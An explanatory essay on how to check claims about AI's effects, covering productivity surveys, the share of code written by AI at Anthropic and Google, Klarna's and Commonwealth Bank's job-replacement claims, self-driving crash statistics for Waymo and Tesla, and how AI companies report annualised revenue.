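*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that scientists save an average of just under seven hours a week by using AI. The figure comes from a survey of 637 scientists, who estimated the saving themselves. That is about 17% of a 40-hour week. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their own time savings by about 39 percentage points, and an error half that size would erase the scientists' saving. The scientists were using much newer tools for different work, so they may not have made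 such an error, but the survey can't rule it out.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. He also quotes Codreanu, who says that 46% of scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. If the seven-hour average doesn't already subtract checking time, a scientist in this group who saves the average amount gains about five hours at most.

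Saving time also doesn't lead directly to discoveries. The scientists mostly spent the saved time on research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. A biologist who gets from idea to experimental plan in a day instead of a week still has to wait for the cells to grow. Google sells AI and helped write the study, so the researchers deserve credit for publishing these results alongside the flattering one.

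### From faster tasks to more valuable work

A survey can at least ask about speed and value separately, as METR (2026) did with 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that people take on tasks because AI makes them easy. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they would have skipped the dashboard and lost little.

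Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

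Faster coding can raise a person's total output by very different amounts, depending on the rest of the job. A model that METR (2026) published in July gives the overall gain U for a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and now codes four times as fast. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), output rises 1.6 times. If code can partly replace the other work, output doubles at σ = 1 (the limit of the formula) and rises 2.5 times at σ = 2. METR doesn't know which value of σ is right for AI research and tried a range. If a company reports only the fourfold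 figure, readers have to guess both β and σ to estimate the rise in output.

### Klarna's 700 agents

To show that AI has replaced workers, a company has to show that the work still gets done without them, not just that AI can do individual tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office and that none, including the two at the top of its capability index, met its standard for an employee. An employer may still need fewer people if AI takes over part of everyone's job, but that depends on how much work remains.

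In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced its AI assistant was doing work equivalent to 700 full-time customer service agents. In its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that their problems took under two minutes to resolve, down from 11.

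Klarna's numbers don't obviously fit together. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 agents, which is nearly four times a full-time job. People who answer chats often handle several at once, and the 11 minutes may include waiting, so 700 could be right or even low, but readers would need Klarna's calculation to know. "Equivalent to 700 agents" is also a measure of workload and doesn't mean that 700 people had left.

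In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The satisfaction scores from the first month had not indicated a problem with quality. An average score can look good even when the assistant serves a small number of customers very badly, and one month is a short trial.

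Klarna kept the assistant despite the rehiring, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 853 agents. The rehiring doesn't prove that the assistant failed, although many people took it that way. A company can automate most of its chats and still have too few people to handle the rest.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers stay.

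The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours, so the drop in calls would free that much time only if each call took about 51 minutes. Even if staff spent a third of their day on breaks, training and paperwork, the calls would have to average 34 minutes. The bot might have saved time in other ways, such as by shortening the calls that still reached a person, but then the bank needed to count that time too.

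The total number of calls also matters. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while staff answer more calls than before, if customers are calling more for some other reason. Overtime was a good sign that the workload had not fallen, and employees could see it without access to the bot's logs. Layoffs show that managers expected to need fewer people, and in this case the managers were wrong, so layoffs are poor evidence that AI has replaced anyone.

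### "AI writes 90% of our code"

Chief executives also state what share of the work AI does. Goldman (2025), in *The new CEO flex*, reports that Marc Benioff of Salesforce put it at up to 50% of all work in key functions such as engineering and customer support. "Work" has no natural unit, so this claim is hard to disprove. Software companies can be more exact because they can count code, but they still have to decide whether to count lines or characters, and whether to include code that nobody keeps.

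In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams, you know, not uniformly" when his interviewer, Benioff, asked about it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the prediction had not come true. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, meaning lines added to the shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts also count. The 50% estimate is informed, since it relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's employees, but outsiders can't check it either.

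Anthropic has since published a definition in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May 2026 and explains that company leaders' figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be too low because Anthropic's system fails to identify some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that other software generated automatically. By January, individual engineers were already claiming more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote 100% of his code, but this claim covers only one unusually keen user.

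AI can write a high share of a company's code without having taken over that share of the old work. Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The same article's introduction instead compares today with all of 2021 to 2025, which can't give exactly the same ratio because output was already rising in 2025.) If Claude wrote 80% of that code, it wrote 6.4 times as much per engineer as the typical engineer merged in 2024. At most about a sixth of Claude's code can therefore replace what people used to produce, and the rest is additional.

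The amount of additional code does not measure its value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes, though surely useful, did not save the company four years of anyone's time.

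Google's figure for the share of code written by AI also depends on its definition. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that AI wrote 50% of code characters in June 2024, counting only the characters that engineers typed or accepted from AI suggestions and excluding pasted text. If an engineer accepts 100 characters, types 100 and pastes 200, AI's share is 50% by this definition but 25% of all 400 characters added.

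Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since quoted a different series of figures, which Semafor gives as 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The 25% can't be the same measure as the 50% that Google's engineers published in 2024, and Google has not said publicly what the later figures count. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Pichai's statement that AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it. Engineers therefore still read the code, and the 75% doesn't account for the time they spend doing so.

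Amodei doesn't treat the share of code written by AI as a measure of jobs replaced. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, because each can achieve more.

The more important question is whether all this makes Anthropic better at building AI, and the estimates for that are lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on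 well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

An eightfold rise in code, a fourfold rise in output by the staff's own estimate and a doubled pace of improvement measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The pace of improvement is closest to what Anthropic is trying to produce, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic had most of the evidence METR found most informative removed from the published assessment.

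## Safety records: the case of self-driving cars

A company that says its self-driving cars are safer than human drivers is comparing two crash rates. Each rate is the number of crashes divided by *exposure*, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened, which companies usually measure in miles. Outsiders can observe crashes more easily than office productivity, because crashes result in police reports, insurance claims and injuries. The miles driven are harder for outsiders to observe, and the choice of which human drivers to compare against can affect the result more than the number of crashes does.

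Suppose that human drivers and automated cars both have one crash per million miles on highways and four per million in cities. An automated fleet drives 80% of its miles on highways, while human drivers drive 40% of theirs there.

| | Highway share of miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Automated fleet | 80% | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Human drivers | 40% | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 |

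The fleet's overall crash rate is 43% lower than human drivers', even though the two rates are identical on each type of road. Its owner could publish the 43% figure using entirely accurate data. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the rates on each type of road, or by calculating the crash rate human drivers would have had on the fleet's mix of roads. In this example, that rate is 1.6 per million miles, the same as the fleet's.

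The cars and drivers being compared must match too. New cars have automatic braking and other features that many older cars lack, so a new fleet should have a better safety record than the average car even with human drivers. Human crash rates also depend on drivers' age, skill and sobriety. They vary between cities and from year to year, so the human figures should come from the same places and period as the self-driving figures.

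A company's crash rate and the benchmark it is compared with must also count the same kind of event. Waymo gives an example in the notes to its safety data. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out at 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should compare its rate with the 3.3. An average fleet would look almost 80% worse than average if its rate were compared with the 1.9.

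How a company expresses the result matters less, but it can still mislead. Tesla prefers to report miles between crashes. Seven times as many miles between crashes means 86% fewer crashes per mile, and ten times as many means 90% fewer, so the difference between "7x" and "10x" is smaller than it sounds.

### When nothing has happened yet

A fleet with no serious crashes may be very safe or may not have driven far enough to have one. If its true rate is r serious crashes per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true rate, a method called the *rule of three*.

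Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death in three of its five areas. The rule of three shows how much each of those clean records is worth:

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

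In Los Angeles, Waymo's true rate is very likely at least 70% below the human rate. Austin is a borderline case. The Atlanta record is too short to rule out a fleet somewhat worse than human drivers, even though the published reduction is the same 100%.

### The federal crash reports

Most public counts of crashes involving automated cars come from one source, the Standing General Order that NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, issued in 2021. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the order requires companies whose vehicles can drive without a person to report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of it. Until June 2025, reportable incidents included any physical contact, and one report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

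Carmakers must also report crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise. The same 30-second window applies, but the threshold for reporting is higher. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, someone must have been hurt or killed, or a vehicle must have needed towing.

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 introduced property-damage thresholds for reporting driverless-car crashes, close to those at which human drivers must call the police. This makes comparison with human drivers easier, but counts from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. If a company reported fewer crashes in the summer of 2025, its cars may still have been crashing just as often.

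NHTSA doesn't require anyone to report mileage, so the order produces crash counts but not crash rates. Teoh and colleagues judged that between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had 10. Zoox's rate would be 0.5 crashes per million miles if it drove 20 million miles, and 5 if it drove two million. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but Zoox doesn't, so nobody outside Zoox can say which figure is closer to the true rate.

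Companies can also black out parts of a report as confidential business information. Lambert found that Tesla files about 85% of the driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, and redacts the narrative in 99.9% of them, along with the software version. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Lambert accepts that Tesla's drivers probably use such systems for more miles than anyone else's, so the large count doesn't by itself show that Tesla's system is less safe. But without the narrative, a reader can't tell whether a Tesla ran a red light or was waiting when another driver hit it.

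All of this depends on companies reporting honestly. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise signed a consent order with NHTSA because it had not fully reported a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The penalty gives other companies a reason to report, but the case shows that a company can leave out the worst part of a crash.

### Waymo's own figures

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Its data page now reports a 95% reduction over 271.3 million miles. The page gives the difference as 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Even with so few crashes, the usual 95% interval for Waymo's count puts the reduction between 85% and 99%.

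Waymo counts a serious-injury crash only when a police report confirms the injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers. It bases the human crash rate on police-recorded crashes on surface streets in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

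Researchers at Waymo published these methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company applies them to new data every few months. Reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they don't verify the mileage. Outsiders can download the crash list, match it to the federal reports and recalculate the rates, but they have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. An error in those figures is unlikely to overturn the result, because Waymo's injury rate would be as high as the human rate only if the company had overstated its miles more than fivefold.

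Critics mostly question what the comparison leaves out. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles to compare. The figures are good evidence about city streets in places like Phoenix, but much weaker evidence about a snowy town or a rural road.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using average human driving as the baseline, because it still kills and injures a great many people. The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. "Safer than the human drivers now on these streets" is therefore a better description of the finding than "safer than a good driver".

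Waymo addressed vehicle age in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars were safer than average, but vehicle age explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

### The insurance institute's check

The most thorough outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes.

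Deciding what counts as a crash was the difficult part. The federal database held 1,692 records, which came to 977 separate incidents after the researchers removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash, which left 736. Of these, 372 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Over about 50 million miles, that is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers.

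But people don't call the police about a scraped bumper. The three researchers therefore read every narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't belong to a well-known company. They answered yes or maybe for 64 of the 372. Counting only those gives a rate of 1.28 per million, 68% lower than for human drivers, while counting all 372 gives a rate 83% higher.

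Such judgements are subjective, and the researchers tried to be cautious by counting every "maybe" as a crash. They also checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". They conclude that their method probably overcounts Waymo's crashes, but the percentages don't quite support this. Across all companies, they amount to about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 coded as reportable. If Waymo's driverless crashes follow the same pattern, counting by police involvement would give a reduction of about 59% instead of 68%. The result still holds, but it is a little less conservative than the paper suggests.

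The 81% is based on 14 Waymo crashes, and the study's interval for the reduction in nonfatal injury crashes is 68% to 89%. Part of the reduction exists because an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, and only 19% of the crashes with empty cars involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% when someone was on board. If the empty cars had been as likely as the occupied ones to be in an injury crash, the reduction would have been roughly 74%. The uncorrected figure suits a city counting injuries, but a passenger who wants to know how well the car drives needs the correction.

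San Francisco shows how much the choice of area matters. The institute found 76% fewer injury crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the institute's 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's choice fits its driving better. But even against the institute's lower figure, with the same allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's current rate in the city would be 64% lower.

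In Austin, the institute found Waymo's crash rate slightly higher than that of human drivers. The difference is almost meaningless because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

The agreement between the institute's results and Waymo's is valuable evidence because the institute didn't rely on Waymo's benchmarks or its choice of which crashes to count. However, the institute still used Waymo's mileage figures and Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes. Its data also end in 2024, before much of the expansion, and the result doesn't apply to other companies.

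Neither source settles whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the institute's data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without one to show that it was doing better. At the human rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have brought about six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo had only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but, sensibly, doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for them.

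### Tesla's "seven times" claim

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The crash rate with FSD on therefore measures the driver and the software together, and can't show how safely the car would drive alone.

Tesla has published crash rates since 2018 and has changed its method several times. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how the company revised its past reports in January 2022. The Autopian quotes Goodall's finding that Tesla had removed crashes in which no airbag or similar restraint deployed, and that the changes mostly affected the crash rates for driving without active safety features. Goodall found this surprising because drivers usually leave those features on. A consistent threshold is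 good, but it is hard to see why applying one would mainly affect one category.

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November Tesla changed its method. It stopped mixing FSD with Autopilot, its simpler highway system, and began reporting highways separately from other roads, which partly addressed the road-mix problem. Tesla now claimed that cars on FSD had seven times fewer "major collisions", meaning crashes that fire an airbag or another one-use restraint, than the US average.

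The largest flaw was in the definition of a crash. Tesla took the US average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and many such crashes don't set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for a May 2026 Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2026). When he counted only airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's tenfold advantage under the older method fell to about threefold. If the same correction applies to the November figure, Tesla's advantage falls from seven times to roughly two.

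Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. In its published explanation, Tesla argues that the tow-away sample is the closest match in severity among the federal sources, since most crashes in the broader police-reported sample cause only property damage. That is a fair reason for choosing the sample, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used all the crashes in it when the same data show which ones set off airbags.

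The US average also relies partly on Tesla's own data. The federal sources don't divide crashes into highway and other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla split the national rate using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. The comparisons by road type therefore assume that the average American's crashes follow the same pattern as a Tesla owner's.

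Teslas are also newer than the average US vehicle, at 4.1 years old against 12.8, according to Reuters. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Tesla should compare FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he calculates that the November highway figures were one major collision per 8.9 million miles with FSD, 5 million for manual driving with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the US average. FSD's miles per major collision are 5.9 times the US average but 1.8 times the figure for manual driving with active safety features.

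Koopman lists more than a dozen other problems. For example, severe crashes can destroy the equipment that would report them, and drivers probably use FSD on easier roads and in better weather. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Koopman's argument about rural roads is weaker. He suspects Tesla of leaving dangerous rural roads out of its highway figures because its ratio between road types differs from a federal one, but the federal ratio compares deaths on rural and urban roads, while Tesla's compares airbag crashes on highways and other streets.

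He concludes that the report contains "nothing useful" about FSD's safety in practice. Goodall was slightly less critical. He told The Verge that FSD looked on the surface to be "performing fairly well", but that he had little faith in the numbers because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions.

The claim has also reached regulators and lawmakers. Tesla has said that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year in the United States. This estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Tesla manager used the figure in an email asking Swedish officials to approve the system. Sweden's transport agency said it would "look behind headline figures". In June 2026, US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's statistics and asked,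 among other things, whether the agency had ever requested the underlying data.

### Teslas compared with Teslas

Tesla has since published much better data to support its application for European approval. Tesla's *Article 39* gives miles and major collisions in North America for January to October 2025, by type of road:

| Type of road | FSD, per million miles | Manual with active safety, per million miles | Difference |
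|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% fewer |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% fewer |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% fewer |

The last row, calculated from Tesla's totals, has the same problem as the opening example. It combines all road types, although 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. At the manual rate for each type of road, the FSD miles would have produced about 752 major collisions. Tesla counted 382, or 49% fewer. Road mix therefore accounts for about 12 of the 61 percentage points.

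A halved crash rate is much more believable than a sevenfold or tenfold improvement, and Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. The five-second window probably doesn't explain the difference, because Tesla would have to have missed about 370 FSD crashes, nearly as many as it counted, to erase it.

Driving conditions are a bigger worry. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust these figures for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may decide when to use FSD based on those conditions. If they switch it off in heavy rain, those dangerous miles count as manual driving. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's newest hardware, while the manual group seems to include older cars. Road mix alone produced a 43% difference in the opening example, so differences like these could account for much of the 49%. To find out, Tesla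 could compare similar trips by the same drivers in the same cars, with and without FSD, or make the system unavailable at random times.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Mismatched definitions can also make a company look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, eight times the human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. But the 14 crashes came from federal reports, which include crashes that many drivers would not report to the police. The human figure is also a national average that mixes highways with city streets.

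The insurance institute's data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Austin had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.8 in 800,000 miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes go unreported, which raises the expected number to nearly 6. Tesla's 14 crashes are then about two and a half times the human figure, rather than eight times. That gap is still too large to put down to bad luck, and it is a poor result, especially since most of those cars had an employee on board to prevent crashes.

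By late November, the public reports covered crashes through September. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes in nearly two million miles since Tesla began removing those employees in January, including three in which a remote operator was driving. Crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Without the mileage for each month, readers can't tell whether the driving got worse or there were simply more cars. Over the whole period, the rate was about 12 crashes per million miles, lower than the 17.5 in Fortune's figures.

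Motorhead's newsletter also reports that airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose in a year by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere. These are again counts rather than rates, and FSD mileage has been growing quickly. Owners now do 42% of their FSD driving off the highway, up from 36% in November 2025. At the rates Tesla gave European regulators, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before.

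None of these figures supports the headline's claim that Tesla's cars have become less safe than human drivers. The driverless robotaxis had at least one injury crash in their two million miles. One crash in that distance is consistent with a true rate between about 0.01 and 2.8 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 1.5 in the institute's study. Tesla will need many more driverless miles before anyone can say whether its robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do.

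## Users, customers and revenue: how financial analysts check

Police reports don't cover most AI products, so buyers and investors often judge them by adoption: how many people use a product, which companies have bought it and how much money it brings in. Money is easier to trace than time saved, because the customer and the bank also record each payment. But adoption figures can all grow while people use the product no more than before.

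| Figure | What it counts | How it can grow while use doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users | Everyone who has ever opened an account | People who leave stay in the total |
| Active users | People who did something in the product that day, week or month | The company adds AI to a search box people already use and counts every search |
| Paid seats | Licences a customer has bought, usually one per employee | An employer gets the product in a bundle and its staff ignore it |
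| Pilots | Trials, often free or cheap | New trials begin while old ones end without a purchase |
| Named customers | Organisations whose names or logos the company displays | One small team in a large company signs up |
| Contracted revenue | Payments that customers have promised for the future | Customers sign for three years instead of one |
| *Annualised revenue* | Recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year | The company raises its prices |

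One sale can raise several of these figures. Suppose an employer runs a pilot with 50 people, then buys 10,000 seats at $30 a month for two years. The vendor can report a new customer, 10,000 paid seats, $3.6 million of annualised revenue and $7.2 million of contracted revenue. If only 1,500 employees ever open the product, none of those figures will show it until the contract comes up for renewal.

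### Annualised revenue, in full and net

Suppose an AI company's customers pay $100 million in one month. Of this, $60 million comes directly and $40 million through a partner, such as a cloud provider, which keeps $30 million and passes on $10 million. The company can count the partner's sales in full (gross) or count only what it receives (net). If its revenue has also been growing by 15% a month, the total for the past year is much smaller than the annualised figure:

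| | Counted in full | Counted net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the latest month | $100 million | $70 million |
| Annualised revenue | $1.2 billion | $840 million |
| Revenue earned over the past 12 months | $623 million | $436 million |

Someone could therefore describe the same company as having revenue of $1.2 billion or $436 million. Annualised revenue also isn't a forecast. Over the next 12 months, the company would bring in about $3.3 billion, counted in full, if the 15% growth continued, but it might bring in much less than $1.2 billion if the partner switched to a competitor.

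Under US accounting rules, a company must count the full price as revenue if it is the *principal*, which controls the service before the customer gets it, but only its own share if it is an *agent*, which arranges the sale for someone else. The method doesn't affect profit, because a company that counts the full $100 million also records the partner's $30 million as an expense. It does affect any ratio that includes revenue. A monthly profit of $7 million is a 7% margin on revenue of $100 million and a 10% margin on revenue of $70 million.

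### OpenAI's $70 billion

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion on 8 October. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's own documents for its financial backers gave a figure close to $50 billion as of the end of September.

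The difference came from partner sales. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, according to Mills. Mills's sources said the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's.

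Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised. If it grew evenly at the quarter's pace, September's revenue alone would be about $77 billion annualised. Compared with OpenAI's figure of $50 billion, that makes Anthropic look more than 50% larger, but when the same method is used for both companies, Anthropic was only about 10% ahead.

The mistake was to report the $70 billion without saying how it was calculated. Anyone who compared it with OpenAI's earlier net figures would have seen a 40% jump that came entirely from the change of definition, much as Intercom's new resolution rate would have made its bot appear to improve. An investor who values AI companies at 20 times annualised revenue would have overvalued OpenAI by $400 billion.

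### How sell-side analysts check

*Sell-side analysts* work for banks and brokers and publish research for investors. They start from a company's filings and look for outside evidence about what the next filing will contain.

Many analysts call a company's customers to ask how much they use a product and whether they will renew. Good reports from 20 customers are strong evidence if the analyst chose the names, but weak evidence if the company supplied them. If 30% of the company's customers were planning to leave, the chance that 20 picked at random were all planning to stay would be less than one in a thousand.

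Suppliers can be more candid than the company itself, and a chip maker or data-centre owner knows how much computing power a customer has ordered. But an AI developer's orders are a poor guide to how much customers use its products. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. If Anthropic's orders doubled, a supplier couldn't tell whether Claude had more users or Anthropic was training a bigger model.

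Analysts also buy anonymised card-spending records, which work well for consumer subscriptions. These records would miss most of Anthropic's sales. About 80% of its revenue in that half-year came from businesses paying for what they used, and nearly half of its revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Web-traffic data has a similar gap, because people who use a model inside another company's software don't visit the model's own site to do so.

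Surveys of technology managers reach business customers better, but they often ask about plans, and a manager who plans to spend more may not get the budget. Job advertisements are closer to what companies do. A company that says AI has replaced its support staff shouldn't be advertising for many more, although Klarna's rehiring shows that such advertisements can have a more complicated explanation.

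The most reliable check is usually to reconcile a claim with the accounts. Suppose a software company claims two million paid seats at $30 a month, which should bring in $720 million a year. If its annual filing shows $240 million from that product, the average seat brings in only $10 a month. The company might be giving large discounts or counting seats that came free with something else. The analyst can't tell which from the filing, but can ask the company about both.

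#### Conflicts of interest

An analyst's employer often wants business from the company the analyst is judging. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, for example, have research departments that could cover Anthropic's shares, and both banks helped sell those shares in an offering worth about $81 billion. Even a 1% fee, shared among all the banks involved, would exceed $800 million. Analysts also need the company's managers to take their calls. FactSet, a financial-data company, has for years found that only around one in twenty analyst ratings on large US companies is a "sell".

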